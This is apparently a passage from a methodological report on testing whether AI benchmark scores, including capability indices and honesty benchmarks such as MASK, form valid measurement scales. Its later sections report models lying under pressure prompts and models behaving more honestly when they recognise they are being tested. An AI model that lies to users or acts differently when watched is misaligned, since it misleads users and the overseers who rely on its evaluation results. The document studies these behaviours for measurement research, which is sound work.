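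The researcher should also allow for uncertainty in the fitted values. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), which extends the neural method of Zhou and colleagues, points out that a single estimate of an item's parameters does not show how reliable it is, and uses approximate posterior distributions instead. A bootstrap could likewise draw new abilities and difficulties from their posterior distribution for each simulated table, rather than treating one set of estimates as true.

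### Missing cells

A 3×3 block is complete only if all nine cells are present. If each cell is present independently with probability 0.8, 13% of blocks are complete on average; with probability 0.5, only 0.2% are. A matrix of 10 models and 20 items has 136,800 blocks, of which about 267 would be complete at a probability of 0.5. If the order of models and items is already known, double cancellation needs only the six cells in its three comparisons, so 26% of blocks are usable at a probability of 0.8 and 1.6% at 0.5.

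A large matrix may still have enough complete blocks, but they may not be typical. On LiveCodeBench, older models lack results for the newest problems, and the Stanford AIMS Lab notes that newer models tend to be more capable. Any complete block that includes one of the newest problems therefore contains mostly strong models. These models may have similar success rates, which would make the test weak. The blocks also can't be used to check whether the problems keep the same order for weaker models.

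Missing runs within a cell can also mislead. In an invented example with 100 runs each, Model A solves an item 40 times, fails it 20 times and runs out of time 40 times, while Model B solves it 50 times and fails it 50 times. If timeouts count as failures, B leads 50% to 40%. If the researcher drops them, A leads 67% to 50%. Either rule may be reasonable, but the researcher has to choose one before seeing the results and apply it to every cell. The same goes for refusals and answers that the grading program cannot read.

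### Related models and overlapping blocks

The models in a results table can be much less varied than the number of rows suggests. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that they included 869 distinct checkpoints and only 50 combinations of model family and size. According to the paper, this repetition is harmless when estimating item parameters but inflates any quantity counted over models. It would therefore inflate a count of axiom violations.

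Suppose these 1,000 models formed 50 equal groups, and the results of models in the same group had a correlation of 0.8 on an item (an invented figure). The item's average success rate would then be about as precise as one from 62 unrelated models. Splitting the models at random does not solve this problem. The study found that item difficulties from two random halves correlated at 0.992, but close relatives probably appeared in both halves.

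Related models do not invalidate the power calculation for a cell when each row is one model with its own runs. But if ten versions of one model share an unusual weakness on an item, they will produce violations in many blocks that all have the same cause. A report should state how many model families the violations involve, and it makes sense to repeat the test with one model from each.

Blocks already overlap heavily in the human tables, and they overlap much more in a big matrix. With 100 models and 1,000 items, there are about 27 trillion 3×3 blocks but only 100,000 cells, so at most about 11,000 blocks can be chosen without any two sharing a cell. A random sample of 5,000 blocks can estimate the overall violation rate to within about one percentage point. Checking more blocks reduces the error from sampling blocks but not the error in the cells.

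In a matrix this large, however, each cell appears in fewer than one of the 5,000 blocks on average. That is enough to estimate the overall rate of violations but not to identify the items responsible, which would require many more blocks or fewer items.

### Design checklist

1. Decide what violation is worth detecting, such as slopes between 0.5 and 1.7 or gaps of ten percentage points in all three comparisons.
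2. Choose models from several families, with abilities spread over the range of interest. Use at least three models, because two cannot violate double cancellation, and preferably more.
3. Use pilot runs to find items with success rates away from 0 and 1, and to fix the order of models and items.
4. Set the number of new runs with the formula above for a few chosen blocks, or by simulation for a whole matrix. Assume smaller gaps than the pilot showed.
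5. Fix the rules for timeouts, refusals and unreadable answers, and fill every cell in the chosen blocks.
6. Simulate additive matrices of the planned size and run the full analysis on them, including any model fitting. Check that the fit recovers the values used in the simulation and that the false-alarm rate is acceptable.
7. Do the same with matrices that contain the violation from step 1. The share that the analysis detects is its power.
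8. If the power is below 80%, change the design before paying for the main runs.

### Reporting insufficient data

The simulations also allow the researcher to report a non-significant result accurately. There are three possible verdicts:

- Violation found: the result is beyond the threshold set by the additive simulations.
- Axiom holds, within the limits of the test: the result is not beyond the threshold, and the power was at least 80%. The report should state the size of violation that the test could detect.
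- Not enough data: the result is not beyond the threshold, and the power was below 80%.

A researcher can classify a single block using the confidence intervals of its three comparisons. All three must be clear to establish a violation, but two can be enough to establish a pass. For example, if Model B on item 1 beats Model A on item 2, and Model C on item 1 beats Model A on item 3, the block satisfies double cancellation whatever the third comparison shows. If the clear comparisons establish neither result, the block is undecided. A report should give the number of undecided blocks separately rather than count them as passes.

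Passing a test with low power is weak evidence for equal slopes, so low power should be reported as a separate verdict. In Student and Read's figures for 1,000 people, 97% of the additive data sets passed, but only 3% of those with widely unequal slopes did. A pass therefore multiplies the odds in favour of equal slopes over widely unequal ones by about 32. With 250 people, the pass rates were 98% and 94%, so a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.04.

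## What passing or failing means for capability scores

If a test has enough power to support a conclusion, the axiom that failed determines which claims about capability the result affects.

| What fails | Likely causes | Claims that lose support | Claims that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models change order from item to item | Several abilities, items that some models saw in training, faulty questions | A single ranking of the models | Rankings within a group of items that agree |
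| Items change order from model to model | Unequal slopes, unequal guessing floors | A single order of difficulty, an additive scale | The ranking of models |
| Double or higher-order cancellation, with independence intact | Unequal slopes whose curves cross outside the tested range of ability | Equal intervals derived from this table | The rankings of models and items |

### When models change order

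One possible cause is that the items draw on several abilities. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* estimated one ability for science and mathematics items (STEM) and another for the rest of MMLU. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, but even highly correlated abilities can lead to different choices of model. Selecting the top 50 models by overall score would miss about 22% of those selected by STEM accuracy, though some of this difference may be noise, since models near the cut-off have similar scores.

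In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures of ability on a public leaderboard. A general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark predicted withheld answers with an average error of 0.21, compared with 0.23 for a single general ability. A single ability can fit even less well when a different kind of test taker is added. The forum post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* placed humans and AI models on one scale and found that some benchmarks are trivial for humans but hard for AI models, so it estimated four abilities for each test taker.

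Contamination is a less interesting cause of reversals. A model that saw an item during training may solve it from memory and outscore models that are better at the underlying task. Researchers can tell the two causes apart by testing the models on new items of the same kind. If the reversals follow the subject matter and persist on the new items, it is more likely that the items draw on several abilities. If the reversals involve one model family and disappear on the new items, contamination is more likely.

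Even when the results don't support a single ranking of all the models, one model may still beat another on every item. A report can rank those pairs and leave the others unranked.

### When items change order

Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, writes that without independence we cannot establish even an ordinal scale for test takers and items. This is slightly too strong if independence fails only for the order of items. Under the two-parameter model, for example, AI models still rank the same way on every item.

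The interval scale may survive too. Ballou points to a theorem about what he calls a polynomial conjoint structure, in which a third factor multiplies the sum of the other two. If φ(i) is the number for a model, ψ(j) the number for an item and a(j) the item's slope, the order of the cells then follows

a(j) × [φ(i) + ψ(j)]

When the conditions of the theorem hold, φ and ψ are still interval scales. The proof scales the models using only items with the same slope. If three models have abilities of 0, 1 and 3, for example, items with slope 1 separate adjacent models by 1 and 2 units of log-odds, and items with slope 2 separate them by 2 and 4. The second gap is twice the first in both groups of items.

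A researcher whose full matrix fails could therefore use pilot runs to sort the items by slope, test cancellation within each group on new runs, and check whether the relative sizes of the gaps between models are consistent across groups. This takes many more items, because each group must be large enough to test separately. Unequal guessing floors are easier to handle, because the researcher can replace multiple-choice items with open questions or compare only items with the same number of options.

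### When cancellation fails, or holds

If cancellation fails but independence holds, we can still say which of two models is stronger. But we can no longer use this table to compare the sizes of gaps between models by measuring them against differences between items. Another source of information might still provide an interval scale.

Ballou illustrates this with a factory where 30 workers rotate among 30 machines. A measurement theorist finds that the daily output of each worker-machine pair satisfies the axioms, and derives an additive scale of worker productivity. Later, an engineer with a stopwatch discovers that output is the share of time the worker is attentive multiplied by the share of time the machine runs. The engineer proposes the share of time the worker is attentive as the measure of productivity.

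Suppose three workers are attentive 25%, 50% and 100% of the time. On the theorist's scale, which is the logarithm of these shares, the two gaps between them are equal because each step doubles output on any machine. On the engineer's scale, the second gap is twice the first. Both scales have equal units, but they measure different properties, and the firm has to decide which property it cares about.

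Passing the tests therefore supports a fairly narrow claim. Two gaps between AI models are equal if the same change of item offsets both, but the gaps may still differ in training cost, economic value or effort to learn. Ballou asked 108 faculty members and graduate students about two pupils, one working on basic arithmetic and the other on topics such as fractions and algebra. Each pupil could answer two of seven questions, and the respondents were asked which one would have to learn more mathematics to answer all seven. Under the Rasch model, both need the same increase in ability. Only 15 people gave that answer, while 47 chose the pupil with the harder questions, 13 chose the other and 33 called the answer indeterminate. The survey was informal, but it suggests that many people mean something else by "more mathematics".

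### "Faster since 2024" on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Claims that AI progress is speeding up need more than a ranking, because they compare one difference in capability with another. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also treats a change in the slope of the trend as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down.

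Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began growing 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the growth at about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it, and warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), presents detecting rapid accelerations as one use of the approach. Such estimates can also inform safety assessments. According to Globaia, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's version of the index when assessing whether AI research had accelerated at the company.

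Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(b) × [C(m) − D(b)]))

C(m) is the capability of model m, D(b) is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α(b) is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter model with whole benchmarks instead of items and average scores instead of single answers. Epoch AI sets the unit and the zero point by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It checks that the fitting procedure converged but reports no test of the cancellation axioms.

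The fitted formula violates independence because its slopes differ between benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI is harder. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%, so WeirdML is harder. If the formula is right, a test of simple additivity should fail if the table contains enough such models and benchmarks. The index could still have equal units through the structure with a multiplying slope, but someone would have to test that structure.

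### Turning acceleration into deceleration

Suppose an index gives the best current model a score of 120, the best model two years later 136, and the best model two years after that 166. These invented scores rise by 8 points a year and then by 15. We can rescale the index so that each ten points count for 70% as much as the ten points below them:

new value = 100 × [1 − 0.7^((old value − 120)/10)]

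| | Original index | Rescaled index | Expected score on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 120 | 0 | 12% |
| After two years | 136 | 43.5 | 33% |
| After four years | 166 | 80.6 | 84% |

The models keep their order, and the expected benchmark scores don't change, because we can adjust the formula that converts the index into a score. But on the new scale, progress slows from 21.7 points a year to 18.6.

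Such a scale can be more than ordinal. Ballou points out that an arbitrary rescaling can lose information about which changes offset each other. Suppose benchmarks X and Y have the same slope and Y is 16 points harder on the original index. A model at 120 then does as well on X as a model at 136 does on Y, and the same is true of models at 150 and 166. The same change of benchmark offsets both gaps, which are both 16 points on the original index but 43.5 and 14.9 on the rescaled index. If a large table of results passed the cancellation tests, we would have a reason to reject the rescaled index as an additive scale.

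Without such a test, the choice between the two indices depends on assuming a particular curve. The forum post *General capability* makes this objection to the ECI, comparing the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions also determine the intervals. It adds that benchmarks depend largely on the models, and gives the 2024 acceleration as an example of the problem.

Reversing Epoch AI's result would require a substantial rescaling. Scores rose by 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year after, so a point gained in the later period would have to count for less than 8/15 (about 53%) as much as a point gained in the earlier one. In the invented example, the later points count for about 46% as much. Such a rescaling is possible, but anyone who proposes it should give a reason for it.

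METR's time horizon is a partial check from outside the index. It measures how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI reports that it also accelerated, by 40% in October 2024. Minutes are equal units whatever we believe about capability, so comparing doubling times does not require a cancellation test. But the result concerns only human working time on METR's tasks, and the difference between its 40% and the index's 90% suggests that the size of the acceleration depends on the measure.

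Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested several curves and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Two straight lines described the trend best, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Because several measures agree, a single badly scaled benchmark is unlikely to explain the result. The agreement does not settle whether the measures have equal units, because the choice of scale also affects whether a trend is straight or curved.

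### How much distortion matters in practice

Domingue examined what happens when researchers fit the Rasch model to data that do not follow it. For certain kinds of data, the estimates were compressed at low ability, so gaps between weak test takers looked smaller than they were. The same compression appeared in two simulations of how educators use test scores, one about schools and one about educational interventions, but its effects were small in both.

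Ballou's results are less reassuring. He studied mathematics scores from 98,760 students in grades 2 to 8, on a scale built with the Rasch model. Progress between grades appeared to slow as students got older. He rescaled the scores so that the median student gained about the same amount in every grade. The rescaling curve differed only modestly from a straight line, but it greatly changed comparisons of growth. The table shows the gain a student needed to stay at the 90th percentile, divided by the gain needed to stay at the 10th.

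| Between grades | Original scale | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.95 | 7.90 |
| 5 and 6 | 2.24 | 4.91 |
| 7 and 8 | 1.13 | 2.35 |

The two results are compatible because Domingue studied the distortion from one kind of wrong model, while Ballou chose a different scale and compared gains made at different points on it. Comparisons between groups at similar levels tend to be less sensitive to the choice of scale, because stretching one part of it affects both groups. Rates of AI progress resemble Ballou's case, since early AI models are low on the scale and recent ones are high.

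The effect on apparent acceleration also depends on which end of the scale is compressed. If an index compresses gaps between weak models, early progress looks too small and the acceleration too large. This may not apply to the ECI, which allows slopes to differ. Ballou suspects the opposite problem in school tests, where item response models may compress the top of the scale relative to what people usually mean by achievement. If an AI index had that fault, it would understate recent progress and the acceleration.

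One alternative is to use only comparisons of order, which Ballou shows is feasible using a statistic called Somers' d as an example. To compare two groups of students, we pair each student in the first group with every student in the second, then subtract the share of pairs the first group loses from the share it wins, counting ties as zero. When Ballou used this statistic to evaluate 237 teachers, it agreed with a conventional method on 47 of the 59 teachers in the top quarter. The disagreement is not purely an effect of scale, since the ordinal method is also less sensitive to noisy scores.

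A similar statistic could compare two AI models' success rates item by item. If a new model did better than its predecessor on 70% of items and worse on 20%, the statistic would be 0.5. Its value would depend on the items, so a drop from one year to the next would not by itself show that progress had slowed.

### Scales between ordinal and interval

Researchers who fail to establish that intervals are equal can still know something about them. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, argues that the usual division into ordinal and interval scales leaves out most of the situations researchers face. He describes scales by what researchers believe about the sizes of the intervals. With an interval scale, they are certain that the intervals are equal. At the other extreme, the intervals may be so unequal that a difference in averages is no evidence of which group has more of the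 attribute. Researchers would be justified in ignoring averages altogether only if they were certain that the intervals were that unequal or, on another version of his account, if they knew nothing about the intervals.

His example is Mohs's scale, which ranks minerals by which ones can scratch which. Textbooks treat it as the standard example of an ordinal scale. Friedrich Mohs thought that the intervals, apart from the last one, were similar enough for quantitative analysis, and later measurements largely supported him. The scale therefore gives some information about the size of the differences between minerals as well as their order, though it is not an interval scale.

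Suppose Epoch AI could show that no point on the ECI counts for more than 1.8 times as much as any other. Progress would then have sped up under every rescaling within that limit, since 15/1.8 is about 8.3, still above 8. The later rate could be anywhere from about 4% higher than the earlier one to more than three times as high, so this would establish that progress sped up, but not that it sped up by 90%. Showing that higher points never count for less than lower ones would also be enough to establish a speed-up.

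The linear programme described earlier can give such bounds from the order of the cells if the table is additive. Otherwise, the researcher would need another source for them, such as the structure with unequal slopes or an external measure.

### Is capability a quantity at all?

The discussion so far assumes that capability could have a quantitative structure and that the difficulty is finding the right scale. Joel Michell treats quantitative structure as a hypothesis that scientists have to test. In a 2000 paper, he called psychometrics a pathological science because, in his view, psychometricians accepted that psychological attributes are quantitative without seriously testing this, and then disguised the omission. He proposed additive conjoint measurement as a way to test the hypothesis.

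Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, agree that researchers often add up item scores and declare the total a measurement without justification. The same criticism applies to a leaderboard that reports average accuracy. But they defend item response theory because researchers test its models against data and often reject them. Each test covers several assumptions at once, including the shape of the item response curves and whether one attribute explains the answers, so when a model fails, any of them could be wrong. Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation.

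Borsboom and Mellenbergh also deny that a real, quantitative attribute has to satisfy double cancellation. An item might lead some highly intelligent people to look for a more complicated answer than the test writer intended. It could then be harder than another item for them but easier for everyone else, and still give useful information about intelligence. Exactly equal slopes would be a remarkable coincidence. They consider double cancellation a useful check when there is reason to expect an additive model, but not a definition of measurement.

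Heene (2013), in *Additive conjoint measurement and the resistance toward falsifiability in psychology*, takes a position closer to Michell's. He complains that he has never seen psychologists test for quantity before fitting a model that assumes it. He attributes this to a reluctance to risk falsification, and cites a finding that the odds of reporting a positive result were about five times higher in psychology, psychiatry, economics and business than in space science. The finding is about published results in general, so it is weak evidence about measurement. In decision-making research, by contrast, violations of proposed axioms led to new theories.

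Heene and the defenders of item response theory disagree about whether researchers test their models in ways that could refute them. The human studies discussed earlier partly support both sides. Perline and colleagues, and later Student and Read, found data that looked acceptable by the usual fit statistics but failed tests of cancellation, so Heene is right that a good fit can be uninformative. But these studies and Domingue's also show that some researchers do run the tests and publish failures. The wider complaint persists in *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)*, which describes measurement in psychology as a promise that failed to materialise, and *On the Goals and Limitations of Psychological Science*, which argues that psychologists cannot reliably measure any construct beyond an ordinal scale.

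Norman Cliff called abstract measurement theory a revolution that never happened. Günter Trendler replied in 2009 that it cannot happen, because psychologists cannot manipulate and control mental phenomena well enough to apply the theory. In 2019 he also disputed the claim that order alone is enough for measurement. Michell answered him, as did David Krantz and Thomas Wallsten.

Trendler's point about control is weaker for AI models than for people, because researchers can rerun a model and write items to a target difficulty. However, they still cannot build a model with a chosen ability.

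If Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right, a failed test on a benchmark does not show that capability lacks a quantitative structure, because the items may have unequal slopes. Michell holds that anyone who claims equal units must still provide evidence for them. These positions are compatible, and together they suggest that a developer who reports scores on an interval scale after a failed test should name the alternative structure that would justify the scale and test that too.

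### The Rasch paradox and sampling temperature

Michell also objected to the way the Rasch model obtains its intervals. If we could remove all the randomness from people's answers, each person would always solve items below their ability and fail items above it. The smooth item curves would become steps, as in the Guttman model, and the answers would contain only an order. Michell called this the Rasch paradox, because removing error should improve a measurement but here it destroys the interval scale.

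Heene reports a reply by the psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma, who argues that the Guttman model ignores the distance between ability and difficulty, whereas in the Rasch model that distance affects the probability of success. Sijtsma therefore finds it unsurprising that the Guttman model gives a lower level of measurement. Heene objects that this argument assumes the distances exist, which is the point in question.

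Testers can lower a language model's sampling temperature to see what happens when its answers become less random, which they cannot do with people. In the simplest case, a one-token answer with a single wrong alternative, changing the temperature from 1 to T divides the log-odds of success by T. In the invented example below, three models answer such an item with log-odds of 0.5, 1 and 2 at a temperature of 1.

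| Temperature | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At every temperature above zero, C's lead over B in log-odds is twice B's lead over A, but these leads are harder to detect at lower temperatures. Telling B and C apart would take roughly 170,000 runs of each at a temperature of 0.1, and at zero all three models look identical.

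Here, though, the information comes from the token probabilities rather than the randomness, because the model assigns them before the software draws anything. A tester with access to these probabilities can read off the differences without sampling. Sijtsma's reply is therefore stronger for models than for people, because we can observe a graded quantity beneath the right and wrong answers. We do not yet know whether equal differences in that quantity are equal differences in ability.

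The temperature also changes the apparent size of the gaps. The gap between A and B is 0.5 log-odds units at a temperature of 1 and 1 unit at a temperature of 0.5. If testers used the higher temperature for older models and the lower one for newer models, they could mistake the change in temperature for a change in the rate of progress. Fixing two reference models at chosen values, as Epoch AI does, removes the effect only if testers use the same temperature for every model.

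Pooling items produces intermediate success rates even at a temperature of zero. If a model solves every item below a certain difficulty and fails the rest, its average score rises gradually with ability as long as the items vary in difficulty. The shape of that rise depends on how the benchmark's designers distributed the difficulties, so a benchmark's slope on the ECI may partly reflect its mix of items.

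For longer answers, and for items with several wrong options, temperature can change the order of the cells. The axioms could then hold at one temperature and fail at another. A researcher can check by repeating the whole test at two or three temperatures. If the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same, the researcher can reasonably attribute them to the models and items. Otherwise, each scale applies only to the models as run at that temperature.

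## What passing or failing means for honesty scores

A score of 1 on a mathematics item means the answer was correct. On an honesty item, it should mean that the model said what it believes, whether or not that belief is true. For example, a model that believes the wrong date for a battle is honest if it gives that date and dishonest if it gives the right one.

### What MASK and TruthfulQA record

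Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate honesty from accuracy by comparing a model's belief with the truth and its statement with its belief. Each of their 1,500 examples has a proposition with a known answer and a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false, such as a request for a press statement. They score an example in three steps:

1. Give the model the pressure prompt and record its statement.
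2. Ask about the proposition neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no propositions, also ask two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
3. Use a judge model to work out what each answer says about the proposition, then compare the statement with the belief. If the two differ, the model lied.

"Belief" here means only a stable answer given without pressure, which leaves open whether models believe things as people do. If a model's neutral answers are inconsistent, it has no belief on that example. An answer under pressure that takes no position is evasive. On a sample of 150 examples, scores based on human labels agreed with the automated scores 86.4% of the time.

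TruthfulQA, a benchmark from 2022, scores whether models give true answers to 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. At first, larger models scored lower because they repeated the misconceptions more often, but this trend reversed with even larger models. A rising TruthfulQA score may therefore reflect more knowledge without any change in honesty. Among 27 models that Ren and colleagues tested on MASK, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. The negative correlation is weaker if we leave out examples on which a model had no belief.

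### Evasive answers and current scores

MASK sorts answers into three categories, but a cell probability needs two. The benchmark's usual honesty score is the share of examples on which the model did not lie, so evasive answers and missing beliefs raise it. The table shows percentages from Ren and colleagues.

| | Honest | Lied | Evasive or no belief | Did not lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 |
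| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.7 | 33.4 | 38.9 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 |

The tiny Llama 3.2 1B ranks last by share of honest answers. It ranks first by share of answers without a lie, mostly because it has few stable beliefs to contradict. A commenter on the forum version of *The MASK Benchmark* favoured comparing honest answers only with lies, arguing that evasion is not obviously honest or dishonest. That method ranks Llama 3.2 1B second and Llama 3.1 405B last. A researcher testing the axioms should therefore choose the scoring rule in advance. A sensible choice is to keep only propositions on which every model has a stable belief, count explicit honesty as 1, and repeat the analysis with evasion also counted as 1.

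The best score on the public leaderboard has barely changed. It was 96.13 on the 500 private examples in September 2025, according to Scale AI, and is 96.28 on the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, where the lowest scores are around 42. About 25% to 35% of each model's results are evasive or lack a belief, so a model that scores 96 could have been explicitly honest only 61% to 71% of the time.

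Developers also change the scoring. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) used 1,000 MASK questions to measure how often the model lies. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) uses a variant, MASK-Rectified, that does not count obvious role-play as lying, and reports dishonesty rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. These rates are not comparable with the leaderboard's, and they are so close to zero that reliably distinguishing them would take about 1,300 independent trials per model.

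TruthfulQA is still in use, but a model's score on an item can change when its answers are collected again. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from the same models more than once and scored them by their similarity to reference answers. The typical model's score changed on 25% of the items between collections, compared with 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests scored by a classifier. One TruthfulQA answer per cell is therefore a poor estimate of a probability.

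### Models as rows, pressure as columns

MASK items differ in both subject and pressure, so either could explain why an item produces more lies. A more informative design keeps the propositions fixed and varies the pressure. In the resulting table, each row is a model, each column is a level of pressure, and each cell is the probability of an honest answer. Scale Labs distinguishes indirect prompts from direct ones, which explicitly ask the model to contradict its belief. A researcher could write both kinds for each proposition, along with a request with no pressure.

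The column without pressure needs its own task, such as a plain request for a paragraph on the subject. If it reused the answers that established the belief, the model would always score as honest, because those answers would be compared with themselves. The pressure must also not change the belief. MASK excludes prompts that claim new evidence, because a model that changes its answer in response may have changed its belief rather than lied.

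If such a table were additive, one model's lead over another in honesty would equal the extra pressure needed to offset it. The invented table below is not additive.

| | No pressure | Strong pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% |
| Model B | 85% | 75% |

Both models are more honest without pressure than under strong pressure, so the order of the columns is the same for both. But the order of the models changes between columns, because Model A is more honest than Model B without pressure and less honest under strong pressure. Independence therefore fails, and even the two-parameter model cannot reproduce the reversal. Honesty without pressure and resistance to pressure may be different attributes.

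With about 160 independent runs per cell, a researcher would have roughly an 80% chance of confirming both leads if pilot runs had already predicted their directions. Repeated runs are worthwhile because a model can lie in one run and not in the next. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of MASK examples when Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt once, and it lied at least once on 63.0% when they ran each prompt ten times. Both figures can be right only if its probability of lying was strictly between 0 and 1 on at least a quarter of the examples. A researcher could adapt the benchmark code in Inspect Evals' *MASK* to run the new prompts.

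Two levels of pressure can test only independence. With three levels, a researcher can also test double cancellation, as in this second invented example.

| | Strong pressure | Mild pressure | No pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 30% | 35% | 80% |
| Model E | 40% | 60% | 85% |
| Model F | 50% | 90% | 95% |

The models keep the same order at every level of pressure, so we can rank their honesty. But Model E under strong pressure beats Model D under mild pressure (40% to 35%), and Model F under mild pressure beats Model E under none (90% to 85%). If the effects were additive, Model F under strong pressure would have to beat Model D under none, but F scores 50% and D scores 80%. We therefore cannot use this table to determine whether F's lead over E is larger than E's lead over D.

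Existing MASK prompts could also bias such a test. Their writers developed them by testing on seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, so the benchmark may over-represent prompts on which those models lie. This could create reversals between them and other models. It would be safer to leave out those seven models, or to write new prompts without testing them on any model in the table.

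### When to report separate scores

In the example with Models A and B, weighting the two conditions equally gives A 77.5% and B 80%, but A scores higher if strong pressure counts for less than 40% of the average. The ranking therefore depends on the mix of prompts, which benchmark designers may have chosen for convenience. It is better to report separate scores when the models change order between conditions, or when users know which condition they will face. A company whose sales assistant has an incentive to mislead customers should look at the scores under pressure.

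A single threshold can hide the same problem. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a forum post, quotes a 2025 rule that allowed xAI to deploy a model if it was dishonest on less than half of MASK. Requests for disinformation make up 12.4% of Scale Labs' private set. A model could lie on all of those and on 40% of the rest and still pass, with an overall rate of 47%. xAI has since published a new framework.

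If the models keep their order in every condition, a single score is enough to rank them. Reporting the conditions separately would still show how far each model's honesty falls under pressure.

### Do safety and honesty items share one dimension?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark and then used factor analysis to see how many underlying abilities could explain the correlations between the eight sets of estimates. This step used the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors as follows:

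- Refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, are at one end of this factor. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, is at the other.
- Truthfulness, based on TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer. This factor had a correlation of only 0.01 with refusal strictness.
- Contextual harm, based on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, a set of health questions. It had a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

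The number of factors is uncertain. Some of the criteria favoured two rather than three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard only the presence of at least two as robust. They also warn that the factor names are summaries, not validated concepts. "Truthfulness" is a doubtful name for a factor that is based partly on harmful requests, and even a good measure of truthfulness would not measure honesty.

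Several factors make additivity doubtful because different items can depend on them to different degrees. With two abilities θ and η, for example, the log-odds of success might be

a(j) × θ(i) + b(j) × η(i) − δ(j)

If the ratio of b(j) to a(j) is the same for every item, the two abilities combine into a single ability. Otherwise, a model with high θ and low η can do better than a model with low θ and high η on one item and worse on another. If two abilities are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.01, about half of all pairs of models will rank in opposite orders on them, and 27% still will if the correlation is 0.65.

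Such reversals would break independence in a table that combined the benchmarks. As with the Web of Lies puzzles, a real reversal between two averages means that some items also rank the two models in opposite orders. The study did not test this directly, and with one answer per item, some of the observed reversals will be noise. The models' order could still hold if a table contained only models that lead or trail on all the factors together.

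A single ability can explain some reversals. HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard rank many models in opposite orders because refusals raise scores on HarmBench and lower them on OR-Bench-Hard. Counting refusals as 1 on both would remove much of the conflict. Reversing the scoring cannot remove conflicts between two factors with a correlation near zero.

Additivity is also doubtful within each benchmark. A likelihood-ratio test rejected equal item slopes on all eight, but equal slopes had the better BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, on seven. The approximation usually used to calculate the test's p-values is unreliable when a study estimates more slopes than it has AI models, so the evidence is less decisive than such tiny p-values would normally indicate.

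A second study, Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), also found more than one dimension. It analysed the results of 100 models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions, without labelling the benchmarks by purpose, and found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning. BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators usually count as a safety benchmark, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety. Some of its questions require the model to keep track of who is who, so a model can fail them without being biased. Individual benchmarks also mixed the two dimensions. In WildJailbreak, the harmful prompts were more closely related to safety, and the harmless ones to reasoning.

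None of these 16 benchmarks measures honesty, and all 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not use MASK either, so neither study shows whether honesty items share one dimension. Published scores give some evidence that they don't. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that among earlier Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had the highest MASK score (95.4%), but Opus 4.6 had the highest score for honesty about false premises (76.0%). If these differences are larger than the noise, no single ranking of the models by honesty fits both tests.

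### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave more honestly when it recognises that someone is testing it. The cells would then describe its behaviour in tests, which may differ from its behaviour in use. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, notes that Opus 4.8 more often mentioned being tested than Opus 4.7 and Mythos did, although another measure showed the opposite.

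Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated the problem by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every HarmBench item, it raised the typical model's estimated ability by 1.69 log-odds units. When it applied only to one category of harm or to prompts with a trigger phrase, the increase was 0.24 to 0.35 units.

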